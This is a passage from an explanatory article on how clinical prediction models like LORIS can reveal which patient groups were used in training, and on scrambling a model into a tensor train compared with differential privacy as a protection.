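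LORIS's developers trained the model repeatedly on different parts of the data, a procedure known as cross-validation, and averaged the coefficients. Suppose that including a small hospital's patients raises a coefficient from 0.30 to 0.32. If the coefficient varies by 0.05 between training runs, that difference is hard to detect in a single run. If averaging reduces the variation to 0.005, the difference becomes easier to detect. Averaging makes coefficients more stable, which is desirable in a model that doctors will read, but here it made the training data easier to identify without improving the predictions much.

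The effect was clearest for the smallest group, 35 patients with rare tumours. The researchers compared models trained on the 964 patients alone with models trained on those patients plus the 35. They could use the parameters to tell the two kinds of model apart 71% of the time for logistic regressions trained once and every time for averaged logistic regressions. They did little better than chance for neural networks.

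These tests identify groups from a known list, which is easier than identifying a person. LORIS's developers had also already disclosed which group they used. The finding matters more for a hospital that wants to publish a model without revealing whose records it used. If a group consists of patients from one small study of a rare cancer, anyone who learns that the group was included could learn sensitive information about those patients.

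### A chain of matrices that hides the coefficients

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues propose converting the finished model into a tensor train, a chain of small matrices, one for each input. The patient's value for an input determines the numbers in that input's matrix. Multiplying the matrices in order gives a single number, because the first matrix has one row and the last has one column.

The invented model of diabetes and age can be written this way. For a patient with both conditions, and with a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, the chain is

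(1, 0.7) · [1, 1.1; 0, 1] · (−3.0; 1) = −1.2

The coefficients 0.7 and 1.1 are still easy to find. But we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two links without changing the result, which is the same freedom that lets us rotate an embedding. With the matrix [1, 2; 3, 7], the chain becomes

(3.1, 6.9) · [7, 5.7; −3, −2.3] · (−3.0; 1) = −1.2

Nobody could read the 0.7 from these numbers. In *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026) note that such freedom is usually a nuisance when training neural networks but can help protect private information in a tensor train. If software randomises every link, nobody can learn anything from the stored numbers that they couldn't learn from the model's outputs.

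The effect of diabetes can still be calculated exactly from the scrambled chain. For a patient under 75, the age matrix is [7, −2; −3, 1]. Averaging it with the matrix for older patients gives [7, 1.85; −3, −0.65]. With (1, 2) as the first row, the chain then gives −1.75 with diabetes and −2.45 without it, a difference of 0.7. With 21 yes/no inputs, averaging over the other 20 would normally take more than a million combinations, but the chain needs only one averaged matrix per input.

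The real method rounds the original model's probabilities to a few levels, so that less information enters the chain, and then approximates the rounded values. When the researchers converted a logistic regression, the effects they calculated from the chain matched its coefficients almost perfectly, apart from scale. They could also calculate effects for a single type of cancer. In pancreatic cancer, every input had almost no effect, because none of the pancreatic patients in the training data had responded to treatment.

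The paper presents this as something a linear model can't show, but a logistic regression's inputs also have little effect on the predicted probability when that probability is close to zero. Some of the differences between cancers may therefore come from the original model's S-shaped curve, or from errors in the approximation.

### Whether interpretation needs readable parameters

People can interpret the tensor train without reading its stored numbers, just as they can with a GAM whose curves are small neural networks. Software can compute each input's average effect in the converted model exactly. A hospital could also remove an input's influence by using the same matrix for all of that input's values.

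But someone has to know which question to ask. If laboratories had used a scrambled chain for kidney function, a critic could still have calculated the effect of race, but people would have been less likely to discover it by accident because there would have been no factor of 1.159 to notice. A doctor also couldn't have done the sum by hand or checked a published copy of the model without software.

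The conversion also lowers accuracy. The next table compares the conversion with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training and limits how much any one patient can affect the result. The limit is called ε, and a smaller ε is stricter. The AUCs are for models trained on the 964 patients and tested on 515 others from the same dataset.

| Model | AUC | Groups identified from yes/no predictions | From probabilities | From stored parameters |
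|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained once | 0.75 | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Tensor train, two levels | 0.69 | 67% | 82% | 51% |
| Tensor train, six levels | 0.72 | 75% | 86% | 51% |
| Logistic regression with noise, ε = 10 | 0.73 | 72% | 78% | 64% |

The two-level version is considerably less accurate, with a loss of 0.06 in AUC, twice the gap in the fall-risk study. The noisy logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the six-level chain, its predictions revealed less, and its coefficients stayed readable. However, its scores were less orderly, since a higher score didn't always mean a higher chance of responding. At ε = 1, which gives a much stronger privacy guarantee, the noise reduced its AUC to 0.57. The chain also has the practical advantage that a developer can make it from an existing model without retraining.

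The tensor train's formal guarantee covers its stored numbers but not its outputs, which the researchers tested only against their own methods and the six known groups. Someone who knows that the tensor train imitates a logistic regression can estimate the original coefficients from its outputs. Using such estimates, the researchers identified groups correctly 75% of the time for the two-level tensor train and 80% for the six-level one.

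This weakness is hard to avoid because the effects a doctor wants to learn from the chain are roughly the coefficients that disclose the training data. Coarser rounding protects patients better but makes the model a less faithful copy of the one doctors wanted to understand.
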